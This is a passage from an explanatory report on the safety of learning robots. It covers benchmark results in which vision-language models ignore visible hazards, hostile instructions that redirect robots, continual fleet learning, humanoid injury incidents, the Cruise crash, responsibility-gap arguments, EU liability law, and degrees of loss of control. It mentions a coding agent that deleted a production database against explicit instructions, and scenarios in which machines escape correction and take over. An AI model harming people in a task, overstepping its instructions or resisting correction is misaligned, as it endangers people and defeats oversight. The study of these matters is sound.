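| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

In the remaining trials, the robot neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task. Such failures explain Qwen's low figure for harm. The table uses reworded instructions, but the rewording made little difference overall. With the plain original instructions, the twelve models refused in 28.9% of trials and caused harm in 37.5%.

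Most of these models can recognise the hazard, but many go ahead anyway. In about half of the harmful trials, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the danger or the potential victim. The models did worst with poisons, and poisoning scenes ended in harm 61.1% of the time. For example, they rarely refused to put a closed medicine bottle within reach of a baby, which is an easy movement that does no harm while the robot is making it.

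Sometimes a model took precautions against one danger but not another. Claude Fable 5.2 took care not to touch a baby but put medicine next to the baby. GPT-6 Astra planned to keep the microwave door clear of the cat but hit the cat, an error closer to clumsiness than to a failure of understanding.

Chang and colleagues found that simply reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Models with a reasoning setting ran with it on low, so they might do better with more reasoning, but asking the models to write down some reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

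Vision-language-action models, which have no way to refuse in words, also caused harm in the same scenes. One such model, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of trials. After extra training on demonstrations that contained no hazards, it caused harm in 34.6%, because it had become better at following instructions.

In 27 of the 91 scenes, the original instruction was openly harmful, such as putting a knife on a baby. The models caused harm less often in those scenes (25.2% of trials) than in the ones where only the image showed the danger (49.7%). Barez tested several such robots and found that hostile instructions can also redirect them into doing harm. He would rather not rely on the planner's judgement at all, and wants safety filters that still work when the planner is wrong.

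### A frozen policy with a memory

A planner that starts from scratch with each request will make the same mistake every time. The humanoid that kept replanning halfway through a doorway was an extreme case of this. Giving a robot a memory helps, and it also lets the robot's behaviour change from day to day without any training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoboHarness*, built such a memory around policies whose weights stayed frozen. It stores past attempts, both successes and failures, with images, a description of the task and, for failures, a diagnosis of what went wrong. When a new task arrives, the system looks up the most similar attempts. A separate vision-language model compares them with the current scene and chooses among five interventions:

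- paint over the target object in the camera image so that it stands out or looks familiar
- erase distracting objects from the image
- rewrite the instruction in a form that has worked before
- split a long task into shorter ones
- go back a few steps and try again

The policy still computes the robot's movements in the usual way, but from an edited picture or sentence. If somebody asks for "that red squeezy thing", the policy might receive "pick up the ketchup". After each task, the system diagnoses the attempt and adds it to the memory, and can revise old diagnoses based on the new one.

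The researchers tried this in simulation on π0.5, using tasks where objects had moved from their usual places. Average success on six tasks rose from 2.33% to 57.2%, though one task reached 97% and another only 20.2%. When a frozen policy seems to lack a skill, it has apparently often just failed to recognise a slightly unusual scene.

The memory mattered as well as the editing. In a test with cluttered tables, the system succeeded 19.2% of the time with no memory and 60.1% with its full memory. Without memory, the system may even have made π0.5 perform worse, since π0.5 alone succeeded 31.8% of the time in a similar test.

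This is arguably closer to the popular picture than any change to the weights. Nobody approves each new memory, and a wrong diagnosis could affect many later tasks before the system corrects it. If the vision-language model mistook a child's hand for clutter and edited it out, the policy would act on an image without the hand. But unlike a few billion weights, a stored diagnosis is written in words, so a person can read it and delete it.

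### Robots that learn from their own work

When people say a robot keeps learning, they usually mean that its weights are being updated. One of the best-documented examples is Physical Intelligence's RECAP, the method that improved laundry folding and espresso making. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) describe the routine in *π∗0.6*. The robots work for a while, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, put things back for the next attempt, and sometimes take over to show a correction. Engineers then retrain the model on everything collected so far, load it onto the robots, and repeat.

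One detail bears directly on the fear of drift. Each round of training starts from the original pre-trained weights instead of the latest ones:

θₖ = Train(θ₀, all data up to round k), and not θₖ = Train(θₖ₋₁, all data up to round k)

Here θ₀ means the original weights and θₖ the weights after round k. The researchers say this helped them avoid "drift over multiple iterations". So engineers do worry about drift, and here they dealt with it by never building one update on another's weights. The data still accumulates, so a mistake in the labels could carry over into later rounds.

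The method can change a robot's behaviour quite precisely. When a T-shirt started in an awkward position, one policy often failed to fold it so that the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. But not every round improves performance. In box assembly, the number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round, then rose well above its starting level in the second.

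Someone therefore has to decide whether and when to use each new version. Physical Intelligence now lets other companies train its models for their own robots, and *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how. The customer's developers upload recordings of the task, fine-tune a model on them and test it, then choose the next recordings based on what went wrong. Physical Intelligence also reports that in warehouses where its models pack real orders, people step in when the model has trouble, and the resulting data improves the next version.

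### One update, many robots

Other groups have made the loop much faster. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT to one central computer. The robots restocked groceries, brewed tea, mixed cocktails and packed shoes, all using the same policy. The computer trained the policy on their combined experience and sent new weights to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. After four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time, the policy's average score across eight tasks was 0.95 out of 1. On the longer tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy that had only imitated people.

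The published algorithm has no step at which a person approves an update, but people marked the outcomes and took over when a robot needed correcting. During this phase, the researchers trained only the part of the policy that generates movements and froze the part that processes images and language.

The largest fleet so far, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), had 96 robots. The policy first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, then only from what the robots did themselves. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on those moments, so a robot that fumbled a phone could learn from another that had got past the same point. On two robots that had contributed no training data, success at packing phones rose from 79.2%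 to 98.3%.

People labelled every attempt in this experiment too, but only as a success or a failure. If a robot packs the phone properly but bumps somebody's elbow on the way, an operator might well label the attempt a success, and the bump would then become part of what all 96 robots imitate.

Sharing a policy also changes how often rare mistakes happen. Suppose an update introduces a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 hours of work. The expected number of mistakes is

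(number of robots) × (hours worked) ÷ 1,000

An update might cause a robot to make a mistake about once in six weeks of continuous work, which a short test would probably miss. A fleet of 1,000 robots running that update would make the mistake about once an hour. A repair can reach the whole fleet as quickly as the faulty update did, provided someone notices the problem and knows which update caused it. Sending each update to a few robots first would help with both.

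### Forgetting

An update can also remove something. When a network learns a new task and loses an old one, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the company trains the cup robot further on folding towels. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

L(towels)

where L is the error on the demonstrations. The same weights also determine how the robot holds a cup, but nothing in this expression gets worse if it starts crushing them. The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix in old data so that training reduces L(towels) + L(cups) instead.

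*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports a drastic loss of ability in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, after researchers trained it only on robot movements. Its score on a test of which objects are in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would have scored far higher because the test consists of yes-or-no questions, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Training on equal parts robot movements and ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline.

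Researchers disagree about how seriously forgetting affects robot skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pre-trained models forget less than small ones and keep relevant knowledge of an old task even when they get worse at it. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing tests make these models look more robust than they are. It reports severe forgetting when models learned from one set of real-world demonstrations after another, though replay worked well.

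The safety concern is that the robot could lose a skill that nobody thinks to test again. Suppose the cup robot had learned to slow down near people, but all the towel data came from an empty room. It could stop slowing down near people while still scoring high on both cups and towels.

### Practising near people

A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes. In the phone-packing task, about one attempt in five failed at the start. That failure rate is tolerable when the robot is handling phones, but much less so when it is handling kettles. Amin and colleagues say that their robots discover new solutions partly through randomness in the policy, so the robots will sometimes try things that nobody would have chosen.

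Failures are expensive even when nobody gets hurt. Yao Maoqing, who runs AGIBOT's embodied AI business, told a forum in Shanghai in July that one failure can mean losing parts or even a whole robot, according to the Chinese news article *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (董, 2026).

The rewards in these experiments are also crude. Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a successful attempt and 0 for anything else, so spilling tea on the floor scored the same as spilling it in somebody's lap. RECAP subtracts a point for every step the robot takes and a large fixed amount for failure, which encourages speed but also treats all failures alike. An operator who takes over in time can prevent an injury, but the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer a harmless failure to a harmful one. Adding a penalty for injuries wouldn't help much if the robot could learn about it only by injuring people.

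### How common is unsupervised learning?

It is probably very rare, although exact figures are hard to come by. The usual practice is still "train-then-fix". Wang and colleagues describe their system as among the first to improve a general-purpose policy through reinforcement learning while it is deployed. In all the experiments above that updated a physical robot's weights from its own experience, people judged the attempts and put the objects back. Walden Robotics' factory robots, which keep learning on the job, are an exception to frozen weights but not necessarily to supervision. (How the law treats products that continue to learn is a matter for the next section.)

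People may soon stop labelling, since learned reward models can already do part of that job, though with the weaknesses that the wrong-drawer experiment exposed. For now, a home robot's behaviour is more likely to change suddenly than gradually. For example, a robot that has always left the pencil cup alone might move the pencils to the tray the morning after the company sends out an update.

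## Robots that have struck people, and who is responsible

Humanoid robots have kicked at least three people since November 2025, all in China, and videos of such accidents spread quickly. But a video doesn't show whether somebody pressed a button, whether the movement came from a stored routine or a learned policy, or what the sensors were measuring. Without that information, viewers can't tell in what sense the robot went against its plan.

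### Two children at robot shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a clown wig performed a martial arts routine at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, China. Its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach, and he crouched in pain. He was not seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, though his mother criticised the staff for responding slowly. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) adds that the parents went to the police.

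The robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the most careful account, notes that the robot performed near children without clear barriers and that nobody has established the exact cause.

RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the boy's parents complained that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. RT is a Russian state outlet, and the parents may not have known how the robot worked. Lim's *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026) reports that shows of this kind use programmed moves, and that the boy leaned in close during the kick. Both accounts can be true, since staff could start a programmed kick by pressing a button. A learned network may also have kept the robot balanced on one leg, in which case learning only helped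 the robot carry out the kick.

According to the subheading of a viral report, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers believed the robot was functioning "as intended". The article names no engineers and doesn't mention the claim again.

The numbers in these reports also need some care. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is only what such an object weighs when it is lying still. Prada repeats a different figure, that the robot's joints can produce over 100 newton-metres of torque. At the end of a leg about 0.6 metres long, that gives a steady push of

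F = τ / r = 100 / 0.6 ≈ 170 newtons

where τ is the torque and r is the length of the leg. A swinging foot can hit much harder than this, because the force also depends on how abruptly the foot stops.

An earlier accident left far better evidence. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten in Xiangyang took its children to a science museum to watch a robot perform. *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), relies partly on the mother of a five-year-old girl, who watched the museum's security footage several times. At about 10:15, the children were standing around the robot when it approached them under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and turned. The girl had not moved, and the robot's foot hit her upper lip. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches.

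*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that the museum blamed the operator, who it said had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. This is the clearest statement of cause in any of the humanoid cases, but the museum had an obvious interest in blaming someone posted there by another company. The company that ran the show confirmed to the magazine that the robot was a Unitree. A museum manager had said that the operator was still training and rehearsing. The family repeatedly asked for proof of the operator's qualifications and received none.

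In both shows the robot seems to have done roughly what people told it to do. If the Urumqi kick was a stored routine, the robot followed it exactly, and the fault was in the routine, which included a kick but no check for a child in the way. In Xiangyang the operator gave a mistaken command, and the robot carried it out.

Some other performances fit this description less well. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. Leaving the path suggests a fault, but 中国新闻周刊 gives no cause. A month later, a dancing robot in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm and carried on dancing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor calls this an "AI malfunction",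 but if the robot had no means of detecting children, its failure to detect one wasn't a malfunction.

中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast that China's robot rental market, which supplies these shows, would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to over 10 billion in 2026. A manager at one amusement park told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can start performing with it, and that the remote control is very easy to learn. His park requires an operator and a safety officer at every show and clears the crowd before any large movement, but no common standard requires other parks to do the same.

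Factories have more experience keeping people away from robots, but they also have accidents. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of a rise in industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

### A remote control, a tether and a padded wall

The incident that looks most like rebellion happened in Shaoxing, China, on 7 September 2026. During a test, a humanoid robot kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). Unnamed developers blamed either a failure in the feedback to the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, so they apparently did not know which fault had occurred.

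The accounts disagree about where the robot came from. *Il robot umanoide scalcia all'improvviso*, in the Italian newspaper La Stampa, identifies it as a Unitree robot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) credits it to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and adds that it was supposed to mimic human movements. They could both be right if the researchers had programmed a Unitree body, but neither report mentions this.

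Kicking away the remote control would be direct resistance to correction only if the robot did it in response to an attempt to correct it, and no report mentions such an attempt. According to La7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere*, the engineer had just started a program when the robot made a movement resembling an attack, turned towards him and kicked. A stored martial arts routine would look the same if the robot began it facing the wrong way.

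Engineers could fairly easily test whether the robot was aiming at the remote control. They could check the log for the commands it had received, then run the same program with a dummy holding the remote somewhere else. If the kick went to the same place as before, the robot was not aiming at the remote, but people would have good reason to worry if the kick followed it. Until somebody publishes such a test, a fault is the best guess, mainly because a deliberate kick would require the robot to have recognised what the remote was for.

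The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes another accident, in December 2025, in which a G1 kicked an engineer while copying human movements. If the robot was accurately copying a person's kick, it worked as intended, and the problem was that someone was standing within reach.

The clearest case of a learned policy going wrong is a video from July 2025 of a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, flailing its arms and legs while attached to a tether. Cix Liv, whose company REK stages robot fights, explained that the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's head was tied. The explanation rests on Liv's word, but it makes sense. A balancing policy learns to correct a tilt by moving the legs and shifting the body's weight. With a tether pulling on the head, those movements may no longer reduce the tilt and may even increase it,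 so the policy commands a stronger correction, which makes matters worse again. If each correction enlarged the tilt by 20%, four of them would double it:

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07

At 50 commands per second, that takes less than a tenth of a second. This is distribution shift, and it counts as a fault because the robot was not competently pursuing any goal.

People easily confuse this video with an incident at a festival in Tianjin five months earlier, which also involved H1. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) reports that the robot "attacked" a visitor who had held out a hand, which implies intent, but the next sentence attributes the incident to a programming or sensor error.

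In August 2026 a humanoid crashed during practice for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It sprinted past the finish line without slowing, hit a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell, sparks coming from its hip. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm the video, but found footage from several angles. In a different practice run, Unitree's "Superman" robot ran into an electrical box after crossing the line. The 2026 games required robots to run autonomously, but that rule doesn't show who or what was controlling either robot during practice.

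Landymore reports no cause from the makers, and at least three would fit. The robot may have failed to detect the wall. It may have learned from a reward for speed that ended at the finish line, in which case it was obeying a bad specification. Or it may have started braking on time and run out of room. The distance a runner needs to stop is

d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is the rate of slowing down. At 10 metres per second, slowing by 2.5 metres per second every second, the robot needs 20 metres. If the wall is 15 metres past the line, a robot that brakes perfectly from the line onwards will still hit it. Nothing in the footage rules out any of the three, so this crash has to remain unclassified.

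Some footage of robots striking people may be staged. On 1 September 2026 in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a shop's robot after it did not respond to an offered handshake, and the robot hopped, then kicked at the customer. The Beijing News (新京报) article *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026) reports that viewers suspected the shop of staging the scene and that the shop had not commented.

### The car that pulled over

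Driverless cars leave much better evidence, because they record what their sensors detect and regulators can demand the records. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

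Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is usually sensible. One camera still had the woman's lower legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

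Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. The recall document, which the US road safety regulator NHTSA published, gives the same cause. Cruise had a strong interest in the outcome of this investigation, but the investigation's explanation was damaging to the company and specific enough for engineers to fix the fault.

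The car misperceived the impact and then correctly followed a rule that made the error much worse. This was a fault combined with a weak specification, because the rule allowed the car to move before it had established that nobody was underneath. Cruise's cars relied on learned networks to perceive the street, but a hand-written test could have misjudged the side of the impact just as easily.

| Incident | Who or what was in control | Stated cause | Sense of "against" |
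|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | A member of staff | Operator error, according to the museum | Literal obedience, to a mistaken command |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | Staff, probably starting a stored kick | None established | Literal obedience, if the kick was scripted |
| Tethered H1, July 2025 | A learned full-body policy | Running the policy with the head tied, according to Liv | Fault |
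| Beijing, August 2026 | Unclear | None given | Unclassified |
| Shaoxing, September 2026 | A program the engineer had just started | Control feedback or a motion sensor, according to unnamed developers | Fault, if they are right |
| San Francisco, October 2023 | Autonomous driving software | A misclassified collision, according to Exponent and the recall | Fault, made worse by a rule |

None of these incidents is a known case of goal misgeneralization or resistance to correction. For the humanoids, this is weaker evidence against those causes than it sounds, because a single accident may not reveal them. Researchers repeated a task with different requests to discover that robots fetch ketchup when asked for milk, but people don't repeat an accident at an amusement park to test its cause.

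### The responsibility gap

In Xiangyang, a person was operating the robot, security cameras recorded the kick, and the museum admitted a mistake, but those involved still argued for more than nine months about who should pay. The family first estimated its costs at over 420,000 yuan, including future treatment, then reduced its claim to 150,000. In August 2026 the company that ran the show offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical expenses, but called it "humanitarian aid" instead of compensation, and the family refused. 第一财经 reports that the company, the museum and the kindergarten were still negotiating their shares of the responsibility. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records a later settlement between the family and the museum's operator.

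This dispute was about dividing responsibility among people who plainly had some. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had a more worrying possibility in mind in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is that there might be nobody to divide it among. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that a learning machine does.
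3. So it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for those things.

To control a machine in this sense, a person must be able to foresee its behaviour as well as influence it. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, the manual helps to settle who is to blame. The manufacturer is to blame if the owner followed the manual, and the owner is if they ignored it. A manual can't settle this for a machine whose behaviour depends on what it has learned since the manual was written. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

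The second premise is true of individual movements, which nobody can predict from a robot's weights. But people can control a risk without predicting each movement. To keep people safe, the staff in Urumqi needed only a rope far enough from the robot, which they could place without knowing where its foot would be at any given moment.

That also casts doubt on the first premise, which leaves open what people must control. Someone who lets an aggressive dog off its lead beside a playground can't predict which child it will bite, and can't stop it once it is running. We still blame the owner for unclipping the lead. Likewise, a company fully controls its decision to put a learning robot in a kindergarten.

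Matthias has a decent answer to this. The dog's owner is to blame because everybody knows that dogs bite, but a learning machine might do harm that nobody had thought of and that no reasonable test would have revealed. The decision to use it might then not have been careless. Perlo and colleagues raise the case of a highly autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake. If the robot had an excellent record and its makers had tested it thoroughly, it is hard to say who did wrong. The kicking humanoids are different, because everybody knows that a spinning kick can hurt someone.

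Daniel Tigard replied to Matthias in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible can mean demanding an explanation, expecting them to put things right, criticising their attitude or imposing a penalty. Many of these practices still make sense when nobody controlled the harmful event. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but they ought to apologise and offer to pay.

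In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps occur, and that even if they do occur, someone still has to show why they would be bad. People are used to harm that is nobody's fault. When lightning sets a barn on fire, the owner wants the insurance money and doesn't usually complain that there is nobody to blame.

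The San Francisco crash is a good test for all three, because it involved an autonomous machine and the facts are fairly clear. Matthias could correctly say that nobody at Cruise chose to drag a pedestrian, and that no engineer controlled how the software classified that collision at that moment. But people at Cruise had decided that a car should pull over after certain crashes, how sure it had to be that the way was clear, and that it was ready to drive without a person on board. They also changed the behaviour within weeks, so they could have changed it earlier. Whether they should have foreseen the danger is still an open question. A pedestrian under a car is not a remote possibility, although the sequence of events that put her there was unusual.

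Tigard's view fits what happened next. Regulators demanded an explanation from Cruise without first having to prove that anyone had controlled the car's decision. Cruise's early reports to federal regulators left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Both penalties were for what its staff did after the crash, rather than for how the car drove.

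Suppose, though, that the crash had been unforeseeable, and that Cruise had reported everything honestly, repaired the software and paid for the woman's care. Nobody would then deserve blame for the injury, which is the kind of gap Matthias described. Königs would ask what was still missing, and the answer seems to be very little that the woman could use. The comparison with lightning has a limit, however, because companies become more careful if they have to pay for damage. If a company could avoid paying by showing that its robot's behaviour had surprised it, it would have an incentive to understand its robots as little as possible.

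So Matthias is right that sometimes nobody is to blame for the harm, but that doesn't mean nobody has to answer or pay for it. A legislature can decide whether somebody must pay.

### Paying without blame

Since 1985, European Union law has settled part of the question of responsibility by making manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if they were not careless. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The first premise of the responsibility gap doesn't matter here, because the manufacturer is liable for selling a defective product, whether or not it controlled what the product did.

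The old law suited learning robots poorly. It left unclear whether software counted as a product, and it freed manufacturers from liability if the defect had probably appeared after they put the product on the market. A manufacturer could therefore have avoided liability for a robot that learned a dangerous habit in its second year.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts deciding this must consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to the preamble, this is meant to keep manufacturers liable for harm caused by unexpected behaviour if they designed the product to be able to develop it. The manufacturer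 of a learning robot is therefore unlikely to escape liability by saying that it did not expect the robot's behaviour.

Manufacturers can also no longer avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared later if it came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and this was within their control. Being able to send out updates counts as control. If the cup robot's company sends out new weights that make the robot drop a kettle on someone's foot, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

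Continued learning can extend how long a manufacturer remains liable. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market. According to the preamble, continuous learning can modify a product so substantially that it counts as newly placed on the market, and the ten years then restart from the moment of the change.

One defence partly revives Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't use the defence just because it didn't look for the defect. The standard also changes as knowledge advances, so a company that controls a robot's updates for eight years has to keep up with research on how such robots fail throughout that time. Member states may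 remove the defence in some circumstances.

The Directive also helps victims who can't explain what went wrong inside the machine. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If a robot on sale in the EU behaved like the one in Shaoxing and broke a customer's wrist, the customer would not have to find out whether the control feedback or the motion sensor was to blame. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

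The children's cases would be harder, even if they had happened in Europe. A robot that performs its programmed kick has not obviously malfunctioned. The family would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a humanoid sold for public shows to stop when a child walks up to it, and the manufacturer would reply that the instructions said to keep the public away. 中国新闻周刊 reports that science museums often have Unitree's robots adapted for their shows, and under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

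A museum that merely operates a robot carelessly is not a manufacturer, so the victim would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

### "Self-evolving behaviour"

Liability law deals with injuries after they happen, while the EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 sets out what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text. It would cover the cup robot and a kicking humanoid, but mostly excludes cars because they have their own rules.

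The Regulation refers to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some degree of autonomy. Their manufacturers have several extra duties:

- When they assess risks, they must include hazards that could arise later from the way they intend the machine's behaviour to evolve.
- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
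- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year so that authorities can check it.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.

The movement-space rule would have been relevant in Chengdu, where the robot left its path, but it would have done much less to protect the boy in Urumqi, who moved into a space where the robot was supposed to be kicking. A manufacturer would also have to satisfy other parts of the Regulation, which deal with contact between people and machines that share a space.

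An independent body must examine a learning system before sale only if it uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function. The cup robot's policy for picking up mugs would not need this examination, but a network that detected toddlers and slowed the arm might. This rule is reasonable if the toddler detector works whatever the policy does. It is less reasonable if the robot has no separate detector and relies on its policy to be gentle. The policy would then be the most safety-critical part of the robot, but it could be sold without outside examination because nobody had labelled it a safety function.

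The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers robots with frozen weights, as most have. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a robot with frozen weights even if it had 3 billion of them. A wide reading would include any behaviour that came from machine learning. The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under it, the extra duties would apply to few of the robots now on sale, and it would also be unclear whether a robot evolves "itself" when its manufacturer sends it new weights every month.

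Perlo and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous, continuously learning systems, because a safety test describes a machine only as it was on the day of the test. The Machinery Regulation addresses this problem mostly by requiring that the machine remain correctable. The engineer in Shaoxing could not have corrected the robot with his remote control, because the remote was in the air. Perlo and colleagues also complained that the Regulation and the EU's AI Act overlap in confusing ways.

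## When divergence becomes loss of control

While the remote control was in the air in Shaoxing, the engineer had lost control of the robot in the everyday sense. Governments and AI researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean something more serious, and their definitions differ widely on how much must go wrong before the term applies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where general-purpose AI has escaped everyone's control and regaining it would be "extremely costly" or impossible. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that make the most advanced AI models, uses the term much more broadly, to cover the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even briefly.

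Whether loss of control has already happened depends on whether the European or the international wording is used. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European wording arguably covers this incident because users could not reliably direct the system, but the international wording doesn't because regaining control was easy.

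Other industries often use "loss of control" for events that last seconds. Stix and colleagues note that in car safety it can mean a vehicle turning away from its driver's intended path. A driver who skids on ice can lose control and regain it within seconds.

Neither AI definition fits robots very well, because both concern general-purpose AI. They would exclude a robot whose network could only clear cups, even if it hurt many people. A more practical test for a robot is whether people can correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. By that test, the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was out of control for a few seconds, although its company could still recall the whole fleet.

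*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains how both can be true. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. If the cup robot's arm jerks and smashes a mug, its owner has lost control of the arm but still decides what happens in the kitchen, including whether the robot stays there.

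Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees, which work reasonably well for robots:

| Degree | Meaning | What it might look like with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | A robot spills a kettle and its owner pulls the plug |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | A fault stops the delivery robots in a country's hospitals for a month |
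| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction | Machines that nobody can stop take over the land and energy that people need to live |

The line between the top two rows is at about $1.4 billion of damage, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. If a serious robot accident costs $100,000, it would take 14,000 of them to reach that line. Stix and colleagues meant to rate separately how severe a scenario's harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so their method can't identify a disaster that is severe but brief.

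A lasting loss of control would also not necessarily be catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even if people could never regain control, they would not always go extinct. They might survive but no longer have much say in their world.

### Four steps to a catastrophe

People who worry about robots getting out of control rarely spell out how a misplaced cup leads to a disaster. The argument needs four premises:

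1. A robot's learned behaviour diverges from what its designers intended.
2. Nobody notices in time.
3. People cannot stop or correct the robot.
4. The resulting harm is grave or widespread.

All four have to be true of the same event, so its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(diverges) × P(unnoticed) × P(unstoppable) × P(grave)

Each factor after the first is the probability of that step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a robot diverges in one hour out of 100, and each later step follows one time in ten. The product is one hour in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why several mediocre safeguards can provide good protection together.

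Multiplying the probabilities this way works only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. A frozen camera image might cause the divergence, hide it from a supervisor watching the same image, and mislead a safety system that relies on the same camera. The two middle steps then become nearly certain, and the product rises to one in 1,000 hours.

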